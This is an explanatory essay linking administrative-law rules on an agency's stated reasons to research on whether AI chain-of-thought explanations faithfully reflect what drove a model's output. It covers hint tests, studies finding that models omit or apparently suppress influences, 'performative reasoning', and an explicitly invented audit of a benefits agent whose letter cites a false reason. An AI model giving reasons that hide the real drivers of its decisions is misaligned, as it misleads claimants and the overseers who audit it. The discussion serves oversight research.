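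In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that an agency does not need stronger reasons for changing a policy than for adopting one. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, but it adopted a stricter policy and found that Fox had broken the rules in two live awards shows. Under the ruling, an agency must acknowledge such a change and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one.

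However, an agency must give a more detailed justification if its new policy rests on findings that contradict its earlier ones, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy. The reliance condition makes the required detail depend partly on the stakes. A claimant who signed a year's lease because the agency had approved her payments has more to lose from a change than one who made no such commitment.

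Canada has a similar rule. In *Vavilov*, the Court said that an official who departs from a longstanding practice must explain why.

### Four drivers of depth

Courts have therefore linked the depth of the reasons they require to at least four things: the severity of the consequences, the difficulty of the issue, the arguments the person raised, and any departure from past practice. When the benefits agent counts the sister's $900 as wages and stops the payment, each of these requires the agency to explain something different.

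| Driver | What the agency must explain | When a short answer is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Why the law justifies stopping the whole payment when the claimant may lose their home | The payment falls by $10 |
| Difficulty | Why money from a relative counts as wages | The deposits are obviously pay from an employer |
| Arguments raised | Why it rejects the claimant's reply that the money was a loan | The claimant raises no objection |
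| Departure from practice | Why the same transfer did not count last year | The agency has always counted such transfers |

The drivers of fuller reasons often coincide, but not always. When a claimant's payslips show income far above the limit, the claimant does not object, and the agency treats the case like any other, severity is the only reason to say more, and there may be little to add. If the statute requires the payment to end, a paragraph about hardship cannot change the result. The agency can still explain any choices it did have, such as when to stop the payment and whether to offer emergency help.

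Now suppose the agency starts counting small gifts from relatives and cuts a claimant's payment by $10. The claimant argues that the rule covers only earnings. The loss is small, but the issue is difficult, the claimant's argument is serious and the practice is new, so three of the four drivers are reasons to give a proper explanation. If the same change affects 40,000 people, severity is also a reason, provided that the agency considers their combined loss. In *Mason*, the Court noted that a decision may be unreasonable if the decision-maker ignores harsh consequences for a large class of people.

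Tying reasons to the arguments raised can also be unfair. If two claimants lose the same $1,200 on the same grounds, but one has a lawyer who makes five objections and the other does not reply, the first will get much better reasons. The people least able to argue in writing are often those who most need the money, so a claimant's silence should not end the agency's inquiry when the stakes are high. The asylum rule offers a better model. Before treating a transfer as wages, the agency could check the file for signs of an innocent explanation, such as a sender with the claimant's surname.

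AI makes departures from practice easier to miss. An official who starts treating family transfers as wages will usually know that this is new. If an agency replaces the model behind its agent, the treatment could change without anybody deciding to change it, and each letter would look normal. Unless the agency runs a sample of old claims through the new model and compares the results, it might not know that it has a change to explain.

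Timing also matters when an agency designs its letters in advance. The claimant has not yet made any arguments when the agent writes the first letter, so the letter's depth has to depend on the other three drivers. Later decisions should respond to what the claimant said.

### Does this let judges take over?

Critics say that requiring fuller reasons in serious cases gives judges an excuse to impose their own views. Justices Abella and Karakatsanis made a broader version of this criticism in *Vavilov*. *The Standard of Review* (2019), a plain-language summary from the Supreme Court of Canada, reports that they thought the majority gave judges too much room to replace experts' decisions with their own. A duty to give reasons that reflect the stakes adds to this worry because it has no obvious limit, so a judge who dislikes a harsh result can nearly always say that the official should have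 thought harder about it.

Later cases gave the critics more evidence. In both *Mason* and *Pepa*, the Court found the tribunal's interpretation unreasonable and then declared that only one interpretation was reasonable. York University's *Reasonably Robust Reasonableness* (2023) welcomed *Mason*, but noted that the Court's review went further than the Federal Court of Appeal had thought appropriate for a deferential standard. *Reasonableness prevails but it's starting to look like correctness*, written by lawyers for the legal news site Mondaq, made the same point in its title. Under correctness review, a court decides the right answer for itself.

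Justice Rowe agreed that the decision in *Pepa* was unreasonable, but wanted to send the question back to the tribunal with guidance. The immigration rules refer to "holding" a visa in many places, and he thought the tribunal was more likely than the Court to notice if a new meaning caused trouble elsewhere. Daly agrees with him in Administrative Law Matters. He describes the majority's final step as undisguised correctness review, and sees a pattern in which the Court finds an interpretation unreasonable and then settles the answer itself.

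The Court's reply is that judges must start from the official's reasons, not from their own view of the law. It criticised the Federal Court of Appeal in *Mason* for studying the statute before reading the tribunal's decision. It also maintains that the stakes affect what an official has to justify, but not how closely the judge examines the decision. In a passage reproduced in caselaw.ninja's *Reasonableness Review*, the Court says that context does not alter "the degree of scrutiny by the reviewing court". sanchom's blog post *Early impressions from Canada v Vavilov* doubts that this describes what the Court does. An official would struggle to notice the difference, since a judge can find more faults either by examining the reasons more closely or by requiring them to address more.

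Daly has a stronger reply. Under *Vavilov*, judges defer to an official's reasons, so if the official gave none on an important point, they have nothing to defer to. This is a good argument for cancelling the decision, but not for replacing it. A court can identify the gap and send the case back, insisting on fuller reasons without choosing the outcome, so the criticism is mainly about the remedy.

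The criticism still has some force, because a judge has to decide which gaps matter. In *Mason*, the Federal Court of Appeal thought that complaints about the missing points were quibbles, while the Supreme Court considered the points critical. Justice Côté agreed with the result but, unlike the critics, thought that judges should openly decide such important legal questions themselves, because even robust reasonableness review might leave too much room for arbitrary decisions.

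Sending a case back also works less well if the agency treats it as a request for better wording. An AI agent could produce a new letter in seconds with the same result and a more sympathetic tone, which is one reason courts are wary of justifications written after the decision.

### Longer reasons, or reasons that face the consequences?

*Vavilov* is better understood as requiring officials to address the consequences of their decisions than as requiring longer reasons. The Supreme Court of Canada said that expecting an answer to every argument would have "a paralyzing effect" on public bodies, but that repeating the statute, summarising the arguments and announcing a conclusion is no substitute for analysis. The tribunal's decision in *Mason* was overturned even though its reasons ran to dozens of paragraphs, while the inspector's decision in *Porter* was upheld with only a handful.

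In practice, the requirement may still make reasons longer. Mondaq advises tribunals to address every relevant argument expressly. The Court demanded less, but the advice is sensible for a tribunal that wants to avoid being overruled. American agencies have responded to similar pressure by writing very long rulemaking documents.

A benefits agency could easily make the same mistake, by sending the claimant six pages of deposits and income rules without explaining why the sister's $900 counted as wages. A much shorter letter would be better:

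> We stopped your payment because we counted the $900 your sister sent you in March as wages. You told us it was a loan. Loans do not count, but we need a message or other record showing that you agreed to pay it back. We know you may need your payments for rent, so we will keep paying you for 30 days while you look for a record.

The last sentence addresses the consequences because it connects the rent to something the agency could choose. "We have carefully considered the serious impact on you" would not do this, and a language model can add that line to every letter with almost no effort. If the law leaves the agency no choice, the agency should say so in a sentence and tell the claimant where to get help.

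## Must the stated reasons be the real ones?

The letter about the sister's $900 could be clear and answer the claimant's argument, but still not give the real reason for the decision. Perhaps a supervisor wanted to stop the payment because of an old fraud allegation, and searched the bank statements for a deposit that would justify stopping it. Courts routinely hold an agency to the reasons it gave when it acted, but they very rarely investigate the official's actual reasons.

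### Held to the original reasons

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was considering their plans to reorganize the company. They paid about $328,000 for shares that would have a book value of about $1.16 million in the new company. The SEC found no fraud, but it made the managers give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. The SEC said it was applying rules that judges had developed for trustees.

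The Court held that those rules did not forbid the purchases. The SEC also argued that its long experience of reorganizations justified the order anyway. That might have been a good reason, but the SEC had not relied on it when it issued the order, and the Court said it had to measure the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

*The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that courts can uphold statutes and lower-court judgments on grounds that Congress or the lower court never gave. The justification in *Chenery* for treating agencies more strictly is that Congress had entrusted the decision to the SEC, so a court that supplied the missing reason would be making that decision itself.

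Justice Black dissented because he thought the SEC's reasons were clear enough and the Court was only requiring it "to use more words". He was right about the outcome. The SEC reconsidered, refused the managers again, and won when the case returned to the US Supreme Court in 1947. But this time it had to defend the refusal as its own policy rather than attribute it to the courts.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the US Supreme Court applied the same rule to a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children without legal status. Elaine Duke, the department's acting head, ended the program in September 2017 because the Attorney General considered it illegal. A trial court found her explanation inadequate and invited a fuller one. Nine months after Duke's decision, her successor,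 Kirstjen Nielsen, responded with a memo that added reasons, such as wanting to send a message that the government would enforce immigration law.

The Court refused to consider the new reasons. Nielsen could have made a new decision on any lawful grounds, but she chose to leave Duke's decision in place, so she could only explain Duke's reasons more fully. Justice Kavanaugh argued that the rule should restrict an agency's lawyers but not its head. The majority answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". People who challenge a decision need to know what they are challenging, and reasons that appear after three courts have found fault with the first ones may be just a convenient defence.

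England similarly limits late reasons, and *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov* (1995) shows that the limit has little to do with discovering the truth. Ermakov had moved from Greece and asked the council for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his account, received no reply and refused. In court, the council produced an affidavit stating that the true reason was instead that he had accommodation available in Greece. The Court of Appeal would not let the council change its reasons, even though, if the affidavit was accurate, this meant holding the council to a reason it had not acted on.

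English courts accept later evidence that clarifies the original reasons or, exceptionally, corrects them, as Local Government Lawyer's *When a decision maker gives retro reasons* explains. The exception is narrow. In the case the article describes, a council had approved 25 houses under a policy that allowed about 12, and its formal reasons wrongly treated the scheme as complying. The trial judge accepted evidence that the committee had known the scheme did not comply, but the Court of Appeal disregarded that evidence because it contradicted the official record.

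A late explanation is especially suspect when its author did not make the decision. In *Nash v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), heard in the England and Wales High Court, a student complained that examiners had ignored events such as her mother's death when they marked her second-year work. An appeal committee rejected the complaint, and its letter discussed only inconsistencies in the examiners' paperwork. Days after she sued, the head of the college, who had not sat on the committee, sent her much fuller reasons, apparently drafted with lawyers' help. The judge said that courts must treat reasons given after a case has begun with particular care, but can be more tolerant while the two sides are still corresponding to clarify the decision.

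### Why courts avoid asking what officials thought

A court could seek an official's real reasons by making him testify. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a trial court had the Secretary of Agriculture testify after he set the maximum fees that livestock agents in Kansas City could charge. Lawyers questioned him at length about how much of the enormous record he had studied, whom he had consulted, and why he had disregarded a staff member's memo that favoured the agents.

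The US Supreme Court said this should never have happened. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how they reached a verdict, and the Court thought officials who decide cases deserved the same respect. In 1936, in an earlier round of the same dispute, the Court had held that the person who decides must consider the evidence. So the Secretary had to consider the evidence, but the agents had almost no way to check whether he had.

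There is an exception for a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". The US Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows how much evidence that can take. The Secretary of Commerce had added a question about citizenship to the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in elections. Shortly after opponents sued, he filed a second memo admitting that he had been considering the question for some time and that his own department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. That led to the release of more than 12,000 pages of internal documents and to the questioning of officials, though not of the Secretary himself. The evidence included the following:

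- He began working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights.
- His policy director did not know why he wanted it, but saw his own job as to "find the best rationale".
- The director first approached Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act.
- The Justice Department's civil rights staff showed interest only after the Secretary contacted the Attorney General, and their formal request drew heavily on material from his own department.
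- The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

The Court found no single step improper. It accepted that ministers arrive with policies in mind, look for allies and have unstated political motives, and it found the decision to ask about citizenship reasonable on the evidence. But the voting rights explanation was the only one the Secretary had given, and the Court said it "seems to have been contrived". By five votes to four, the Court sent the decision back, and the government soon dropped the question from the census.

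Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before cancelled an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate explanation. He feared that opponents of any controversial policy would now allege pretext and demand the agency's files. The majority answered that such a large record is rare in such cases "and it should be". That rarity limits the disruption, but it also means that an official careful enough to leave no such documents would probably have succeeded with the same false reason.

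### Did the minister think about it at all?

Australian courts are more willing to ask whether an official gave a case real thought. *Tickner v Chapman* (1995) concerned a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. Aboriginal women said the area was sacred, for reasons they refused to disclose publicly, and the minister banned the bridge. The Federal Court held the ban invalid because the minister had relied on a summary of the representations that a statute required him to consider.

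Pasquale quotes Justice Burchett's explanation that the minister had "to apply his own mind to the issues". Staff could help him find out what the documents contained, but he could not adopt their opinion of the documents' worth. As in the English planning case about Mrs Porter's mobile home, the stricter rule would not necessarily help the people with most to lose, and here it defeated a decision in the women's favour.

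The duty concerns what happened in the minister's mind, but courts have to rely on external evidence to find a breach. *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017) involved more than 700 pages of submissions. The evidence indicated that the minister had spent at most 43 minutes on that case and another one before cancelling both men's visas. The court inferred that he could not have given the cases proper consideration. A breach would be much harder to prove if a minister had kept the files for a week without opening them.

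### Do people know their own reasons?

Even an honest official may give the wrong reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who read about an experiment often guessed the same causes as the people who had taken part. They concluded that people often explain their own behaviour from general beliefs about what usually causes such behaviour.

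Critics narrowed this conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) argued that many participants had no fair chance of giving the right answer, because each saw only one version of the experiment and could not know what the researchers had varied. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued that people are much better at saying what they are thinking during a task than at explaining it later. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) questioned the stockings result. If shoppers inspected the pairs from left to right and tended to favour the latest one, position affected their choice only indirectly, and they may have reported their immediate reasons correctly.

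Caputo relies on the 1977 article for the claim that people normally rationalise their judgments afterwards. This claim is too strong for much of what officials do. Shoppers choosing between identical stockings had no good reason to report, but a clerk who finds payslips above the income limit has an obvious one. The research is more worrying for decisions such as whether a claimant seems honest, where an accent or a nervous manner might influence an official who sincerely denies it.

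Courts check whether an agency gave its reasons in time and whether those reasons agree with the file and with each other, which is less than verifying that they were the real reasons. Caputo calls this accountability for what experts say they did, and observes that experienced officials learn to write documents that survive review. The checks are still useful, because an official who has to commit to a reason early may have to abandon a decision that the evidence doesn't support, and one who lies has to keep the lie consistent with documents that other people wrote.

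### Is a chain of thought more like a record or a rationalisation?

If the agency saves its agent's chain of thought, a court could treat the text much like the junior officer's notes in *Baker*, which served as the government's reasons. The text has one advantage over most official records, because the model writes it while working towards a result, whereas officials often write their reasons once they know the result. That makes it closer to the thinking aloud that Ericsson and Simon favoured.

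An explanation that a model writes two months later, when the claimant complains, is more like the second letter in *Nash*. The model has no memory of the original decision. It reads the saved file and works out what would probably explain the result, much as Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders did. By then the agency may be using a newer model, which would be explaining a decision it did not make. The agency could also generate 20 explanations and send the one its lawyers liked best. Under the rule in *Chenery* and *Ermakov*, the later explanation could clarify the saved reasons but not replace them.

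The comparison with a record has weaknesses too. A chain of thought written at the time of the decision can still be inaccurate, and researchers have found that models often leave out a factor that changed their answer. The census documents were also valuable because they came from many people who hadn't agreed on a story when they wrote to each other, whereas a chain of thought has a single author. The nearest equivalent to independent evidence is the agency's automatic log of what the agent did. If the chain of thought discusses a bank statement that the agent never opened, a reviewer can detect the problem from the log, as the court did from the 43 minutes in *Carrascalao*.

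Even a perfectly accurate chain of thought would not rule out pretext. Managers could tell the agent to count transfers from relatives because they want to cut spending, but tell the public that the aim is to prevent fraud. The agent would apply the instruction and accurately record doing so. Evidence of the real motive would be in the managers' emails, so a court would still need the kind of documents that exposed the pretext for the census question.

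### Running the decision again

The analogy fails most clearly when someone wants to test a stated reason. An official who has decided a claim cannot forget it and decide it again with one fact changed. Researchers can send slightly different files to many officials, but this measures how the group behaves and doesn't reveal why one official refused one claim. An agency can, however, give the same model the same file as often as it likes.

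Suppose the letter says that the agent stopped the payment because of the sister's $900. The file also contains an old fraud allegation, which investigators dismissed. An auditor runs each version of the file 100 times because a model's answers can vary. The results below are invented.

| Version of the file | Runs in which the agent stops the payment |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 94 |
| Without the $900 transfer | 91 |
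| With a signed loan agreement for the $900 | 92 |
| Without the old fraud allegation | 12 |

The allegation made a very large difference and the transfer almost none. No court could get comparable evidence about a human caseworker, however long the questioning. Caputo recommends this general kind of test, in which overseers compare a model's explanation with its behaviour in similar cases and check the cited evidence against the file.

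Such tests need careful interpretation. If the claimant received two transfers and either would have put her over the limit, removing one changes nothing, although both may have mattered, so the auditor would have to remove them together. A change can also make the file inconsistent, for example if a deposit disappears but the closing balance stays the same, and the model may then react to the inconsistency. The tests also measure how the model tends to behave, so they cannot prove what happened when the claimant lost her payment. The exact model and instructions need to be kept along with the claimant's data, because otherwise the auditor would be testing a different system.

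Rerunning claims also creates a legal risk. An agency that loses the argument about the $900 might rerun the claim without it, find that the agent still stops the payment, and tell the court that the mistake made no difference. That would be the late justification that *Chenery* excludes. Rerunning a claim is a good way to test the reason an agency gave, but the agency should not be able to use it to find a new one.

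### Do higher stakes require more proof of sincerity?

American law gives only weak support to this idea. In the census case, the Court said that agencies must offer genuine justifications "for important decisions", and in *Regents* it said that the government should follow the rules strictly "particularly when so much is at stake". But the rules themselves don't vary with the stakes. The ban on justifying a decision with reasons offered afterward protected a few company managers in *Chenery* and 700,000 immigrants in *Regents*. Similarly, a court may question officials about their motives only when there is strong evidence of misconduct, however serious the consequences of the decision.

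English law links the scrutiny of reasons to the stakes more directly. The judge in *Nash* thought that courts should examine late reasons most closely where important human rights are involved, as in asylum cases, and could accept them more readily when less was at stake. But this applies only to reasons given late, so an official who gives a false reason on time faces no closer examination in a serious case than in a minor one.

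In practice, large disputes get more investigation because they attract opponents who can pay for it. States and cities fought the census question through three levels of courts. A claimant who loses $1,200 a month is unlikely to obtain 12,000 pages of internal documents. She would need evidence of bad faith to request them, and she may have none without the documents themselves.

Two of the main objections to investigating officials are much weaker for a model. Cross-examining a cabinet minister takes up the minister's time and intrudes on another branch of government, but rerunning a benefits claim through a model does neither and may cost very little. An agency could test a random sample of stopped payments, and every fraud referral, without first having grounds to suspect that a stated reason was false. The objections remain as strong when the managers who wrote the model's instructions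 are the ones suspected.

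## Do an AI model's stated reasons match what drove its output?

In the hypothetical audit of the benefits agent, an old fraud allegation decided the result, but the letter gave the sister's $900 as the reason. Researchers have looked for the same mismatch in real language models, mostly by planting something in a question and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. They often find one, though how often depends on the model, what they plant and how they classify the text. Some evidence suggests that the chain of thought is least informative on the questions that are easiest for the models.

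### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions. In one of their examples, a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. It works out that the longest side is 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

A written reasoning step is causally relevant if it makes a difference to the model's answer. If the model gives the same answer when a step is replaced with its opposite, the step was irrelevant. In one experiment, researchers deleted the line "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working for the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12.

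Causal dependence means the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning. Suppose the triangle prompt also contains a false line saying the three sides add up to 32 cm. The model may work out the sides correctly, then copy the 32 at the end without saying where it came from.

The text is complete if it includes every critical factor. In a 2023 experiment, researchers arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned position, and neither did those of the shoppers whom Nisbett and Wilson asked to choose between stockings.

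Soundness means that the steps meet the proper standards, such as those of logic or law. A model breaks this condition if it writes that the longest side is 16 cm and then adds 13 cm instead, without correcting itself. Adding 16 cm would give 33 cm, so the model must have found the right answer in some other way.

Barez and colleagues accept that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but they then describe all four conditions, including soundness, as jointly necessary. For someone contesting a decision, soundness should probably not be a condition. If the agent counted the $900 as wages because it misread the income rule, the claimant needs a chain of thought that records the misreading. A version that corrected the mistake would be sound, but it would hide her best ground of appeal.

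### The hint test

The most common test looks for a single missing factor:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again with a planted hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to C, because the hint probably changed those answers.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

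The score is a simple fraction:

> Acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions, the model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them, and 50 of those 200 chains of thought acknowledge the hint. The acknowledgment rate is 25%. The other 800 questions are excluded because the hint had no visible effect on them.

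A few switches may happen by chance. Researchers can prevent most of these by setting the model to always choose its most probable output.

An agency could run a version of this test on its own agent. It would add a caseworker's note saying "I think this is wages" to claim files, find the claims in which the note changed the result, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the note.

In the best-known results, from 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Newer models have replaced both. The unfaithful chains of thought also tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so an agency could not have treated length as a sign of faithfulness.

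### Results for newer models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. The study used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did, so an agency can't assume that a bigger model will give a fuller account. Young did not test the leading proprietary models.

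The best of these scores is far above the 2025 figures, but each study's scores depend heavily on its method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in a study by Chen and colleagues and 59% in one by James Chua and Owain Evans. In a third study, which Young describes, the same model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Whether a text acknowledges a hint is also a matter of judgement. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 switched answers, and the measured rates of acknowledgement differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was somebody's opinion, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more often than chance.

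Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer that a user reads. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The gap may instead arise because answers are short and leave out most of the working. A keyword search may also count a text that mentions the hint only to dismiss it. Whatever the cause, a claimant who receives only the agent's letter could miss a factor that an auditor would find in the saved chain of thought.

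### Does leaving out the hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many components working at once, and a chain of thought has to turn this into a single sequence of words, so it always leaves something out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still describe other factors correctly, but the hint test scores it as zero.

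They first repeated the hint test on three small models and got the usual result, with at least 80% of the switched answers counting as unfaithful. They then tested the same chains of thought in other ways. In one test, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the text must have contributed to the original one. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. They also trained the models to forget individual steps. For one model, at least half of the chains of thought that they could assess contained a step that affected the answer.

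For their other argument, Zaman and Srivastava had each model answer every question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90% at 16 attempts for Google's Gemma model, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. It hardly rose with more attempts when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or in a pattern of black squares. They think the rise shows that many of the texts were incomplete, since more attempts would not raise the chance of a mention if a model's account were truly unfaithful.

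Even a low rate of disclosure per attempt can produce the 90% figure. If the hint independently has only a 13% chance of appearing in each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in 16 attempts is about 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶). An auditor who can rerun the case might find the repeated attempts useful, but the claimant gets a decision based on one attempt.

Zaman and Srivastava argue convincingly that a missing hint does not prove that the rest of the text is false, and they do not argue that all chains of thought are faithful. But an incomplete account can still be inadequate for the person who has to answer it. If the fraud allegation was the main reason for stopping the payment, learning that the three deposits also played a part doesn't help the claimant much.

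Most of these experiments used models with three to eight billion parameters, although Zaman and Srivastava report similar results for larger models and reasoning models. The studies' findings also differ on which hints models leave out. In Zaman and Srivastava's study, models mentioned a professor's opinion more often than the other hints. In Young's, models acknowledged hints that invited them to agree with somebody 53.9% of the time, among the lowest rates for any type of hint.

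Some people think faithfulness is too strict a standard, since human officials often misreport their own reasons. Barez and colleagues reply that people in important jobs face cross-examination and leave documents, while users often accept a chain of thought without such checks. They add that researchers may inspect a model's internal activity, but nobody may freely inspect an official's brain. The second point is stronger because American courts, as the *Morgan* case showed, rarely let anyone cross-examine an official about a decision.

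### Deleting or altering the steps

In another test, the researcher keeps the question the same but deletes a step in the chain of thought, rewords it or adds a mistake, then has the model finish from there. If the answer rarely changes, the written steps probably had little effect on it. An auditor could change "the $900 counts as wages" to "the $900 does not count as wages" and see whether the agent still stops the payment.

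The test has a serious weakness. The edited text may be unlike anything the model would have written, and models can behave unpredictably when given unusual text. If the answer changes, the auditor can't easily tell whether the step mattered or the unusual text caused the change. Barez and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem.

An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the deleted step may still have played a part in the original answer. A model asked for the square root of 144 may recall the answer, calculate it and match the question to similar ones at the same time. If an edit blocks one of these routes, another can still produce the answer. In the same way, either of the two large transfers could have put the claimant over the income limit on its own.

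When written reasoning improves a model's answers, the improvement may not come from what the text means, because writing any text lets the model do more computation. Researchers have found that some models can solve more problems if they first produce a row of dots, and that models trained on corrupted reasoning can do about as well as models trained on correct reasoning.

Researchers can get closer to what caused an output by directly changing the model's internal activity. But the detailed methods take a lot of resources and work poorly on large models and long texts, and the less demanding methods give only a rough picture. Barez and colleagues would also like developers to build models that are easier to interpret.

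### When the task is too hard to do without writing

The main argument for relying on the chain of thought is that models sometimes need it to work out an answer. Most people can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. If they do it on paper, the paper shows much of how they got the answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in August 2025 that a chain of thought can be very informative for this reason, even if it fails the hint test. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warned that it may be fragile.

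The hint test is a harsh one because a model can easily use a hint to a multiple-choice question without writing anything down.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested the effect of difficulty more directly. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the model's final answer while the model was still writing. They also had a second model read only the text so far and report whether the text had reached an answer. When the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can find one in the text, the first model has in effect settled the question but is still writing as if it were open. They call this performative reasoning.

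The researchers compared how quickly the two predictions improved as the text went on. A figure near zero means the predictions improved together, so the text kept pace with the model's internal activity.

| Model | Easier questions, mostly recall | Hard graduate-level science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On one of the easier questions, which asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the model had written a word. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through the four options three times. On a question about computer code, by contrast, the probe's prediction was wrong at first and changed at about the point where the model noted which version of the programming language the question specified.

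Signs of hesitation in the text, such as reconsidering an option, were about half as common when the probe was confident throughout. So they usually seem to reflect real uncertainty, although Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when the text changes direction and when the probe does.

This evidence is good but limited. The study concentrated on two models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The sets differ in kind as well as difficulty, since one mainly requires recall and the other requires several steps of reasoning. GPT-OSS also had a considerable gap on the hard questions. The comparison between model sizes helps because it holds the questions constant. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 had a smaller gap on the easier questions, which were presumably harder for them.

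A model's written reasoning can also be unfaithful on hard problems. Barez and colleagues describe models that made nonsensical leaps in their reasoning on university-level competition maths and still reached the correct answer. They consider it an open question which tasks produce faithful reasoning, and whether anyone can predict this for a single question or only for a type of task.

Performative reasoning can also be accurate. A clerk who sees payslips far above the income limit knows the result before writing anything, and may then give the right reason. The probe shows that the model reached its answer early, but this doesn't show that the reasons it wrote afterwards are false.

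### Difficult decisions and important ones

If these findings hold more widely, a chain of thought will reveal more when a decision is difficult for the model, regardless of the stakes. Adding up three deposits and comparing the total with the income limit is trivial for a modern model, but a claimant can lose their home because of the result. Working out a $10 adjustment after two backdated rule changes and a mid-month move is much harder. The agent's text would therefore probably reveal more about how it calculated the $10 adjustment than about why it stopped the $1,200 payment.

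This is a problem for any rule that simply requires more reasoning as the stakes rise. If a legislature required a chain of thought of at least 2,000 words before an agent stops a payment, the agent would comply, but most of the extra text might resemble the three passes through the options for "New World Order".

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, points out in its *Technical primer* (2026) that an agent can do more harm when it has more access and the stakes are higher. This potential for harm is a reason to want better evidence about the agent, but it doesn't make the agent's chain of thought more informative.

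The link to stakes is still an inference, because neither Young nor Boppana and colleagues varied the stakes while keeping the difficulty the same. A model might reason differently when a prompt describes serious consequences. One fairly easy test would be to give an agent the same file with a monthly payment of $12 in one version and $1,200 in the other.

Other people can often check easy decisions without reading the chain of thought. For example, anyone with the bank statement can add up three deposits. The worst case is a judgement that a model makes quickly and nobody can check, such as whether the claimant's story about a loan sounds honest. A fraud referral might depend almost entirely on that judgement. For such a decision, testing how the agent treats similar claimants would be safer than trusting its explanation of this one.

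### Who relies on the chain of thought?

Researchers in some high-stakes fields rely on the chain of thought more than other researchers do. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers about the chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o sort them by how the papers used it. They counted a paper as relying on the chain of thought when its methods or safety claims would fail if that text did not reflect the model's computation. For example, a paper might diagnose a model's errors by reading its reasoning.

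| Field | Papers relying on it | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All papers | 217 of 1,000 | 21.7% |
| Medicine | 14 of 35 | 40% |
| Autonomous robots | 14 of 37 | 38% |
| Law and finance | 3 of 13 | 23% |

The samples for individual fields are small. The 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 56% for the medical share and about 8% to 50% for the law and finance share. So the survey gives some evidence that medical researchers rely on the chain of thought more than average, but almost none about lawyers.

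The overall figure is probably too high. When Barez and colleagues classified 100 random papers themselves, they disagreed with GPT-4o about ten it had counted as relying on the chain of thought. If GPT-4o had counted about 22 papers in the sample, the same share as in the full set, nearly half were wrongly counted. The true share could then be closer to 12%, unless GPT-4o also missed some. Nearly all of the ten used chains of thought as part of a method, for instance as a training signal, without claiming that the chains explained anything. The three high-stakes fields got extra checks, so the gap between medicine and the average may be wider than it looks.

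The survey covers researchers' papers rather than hospital practice. A medical paper can call a model's diagnosis transparent even if no doctor has ever used the model, but a hospital or agency that buys such a system may repeat the claim.

### Newer models need the writing less

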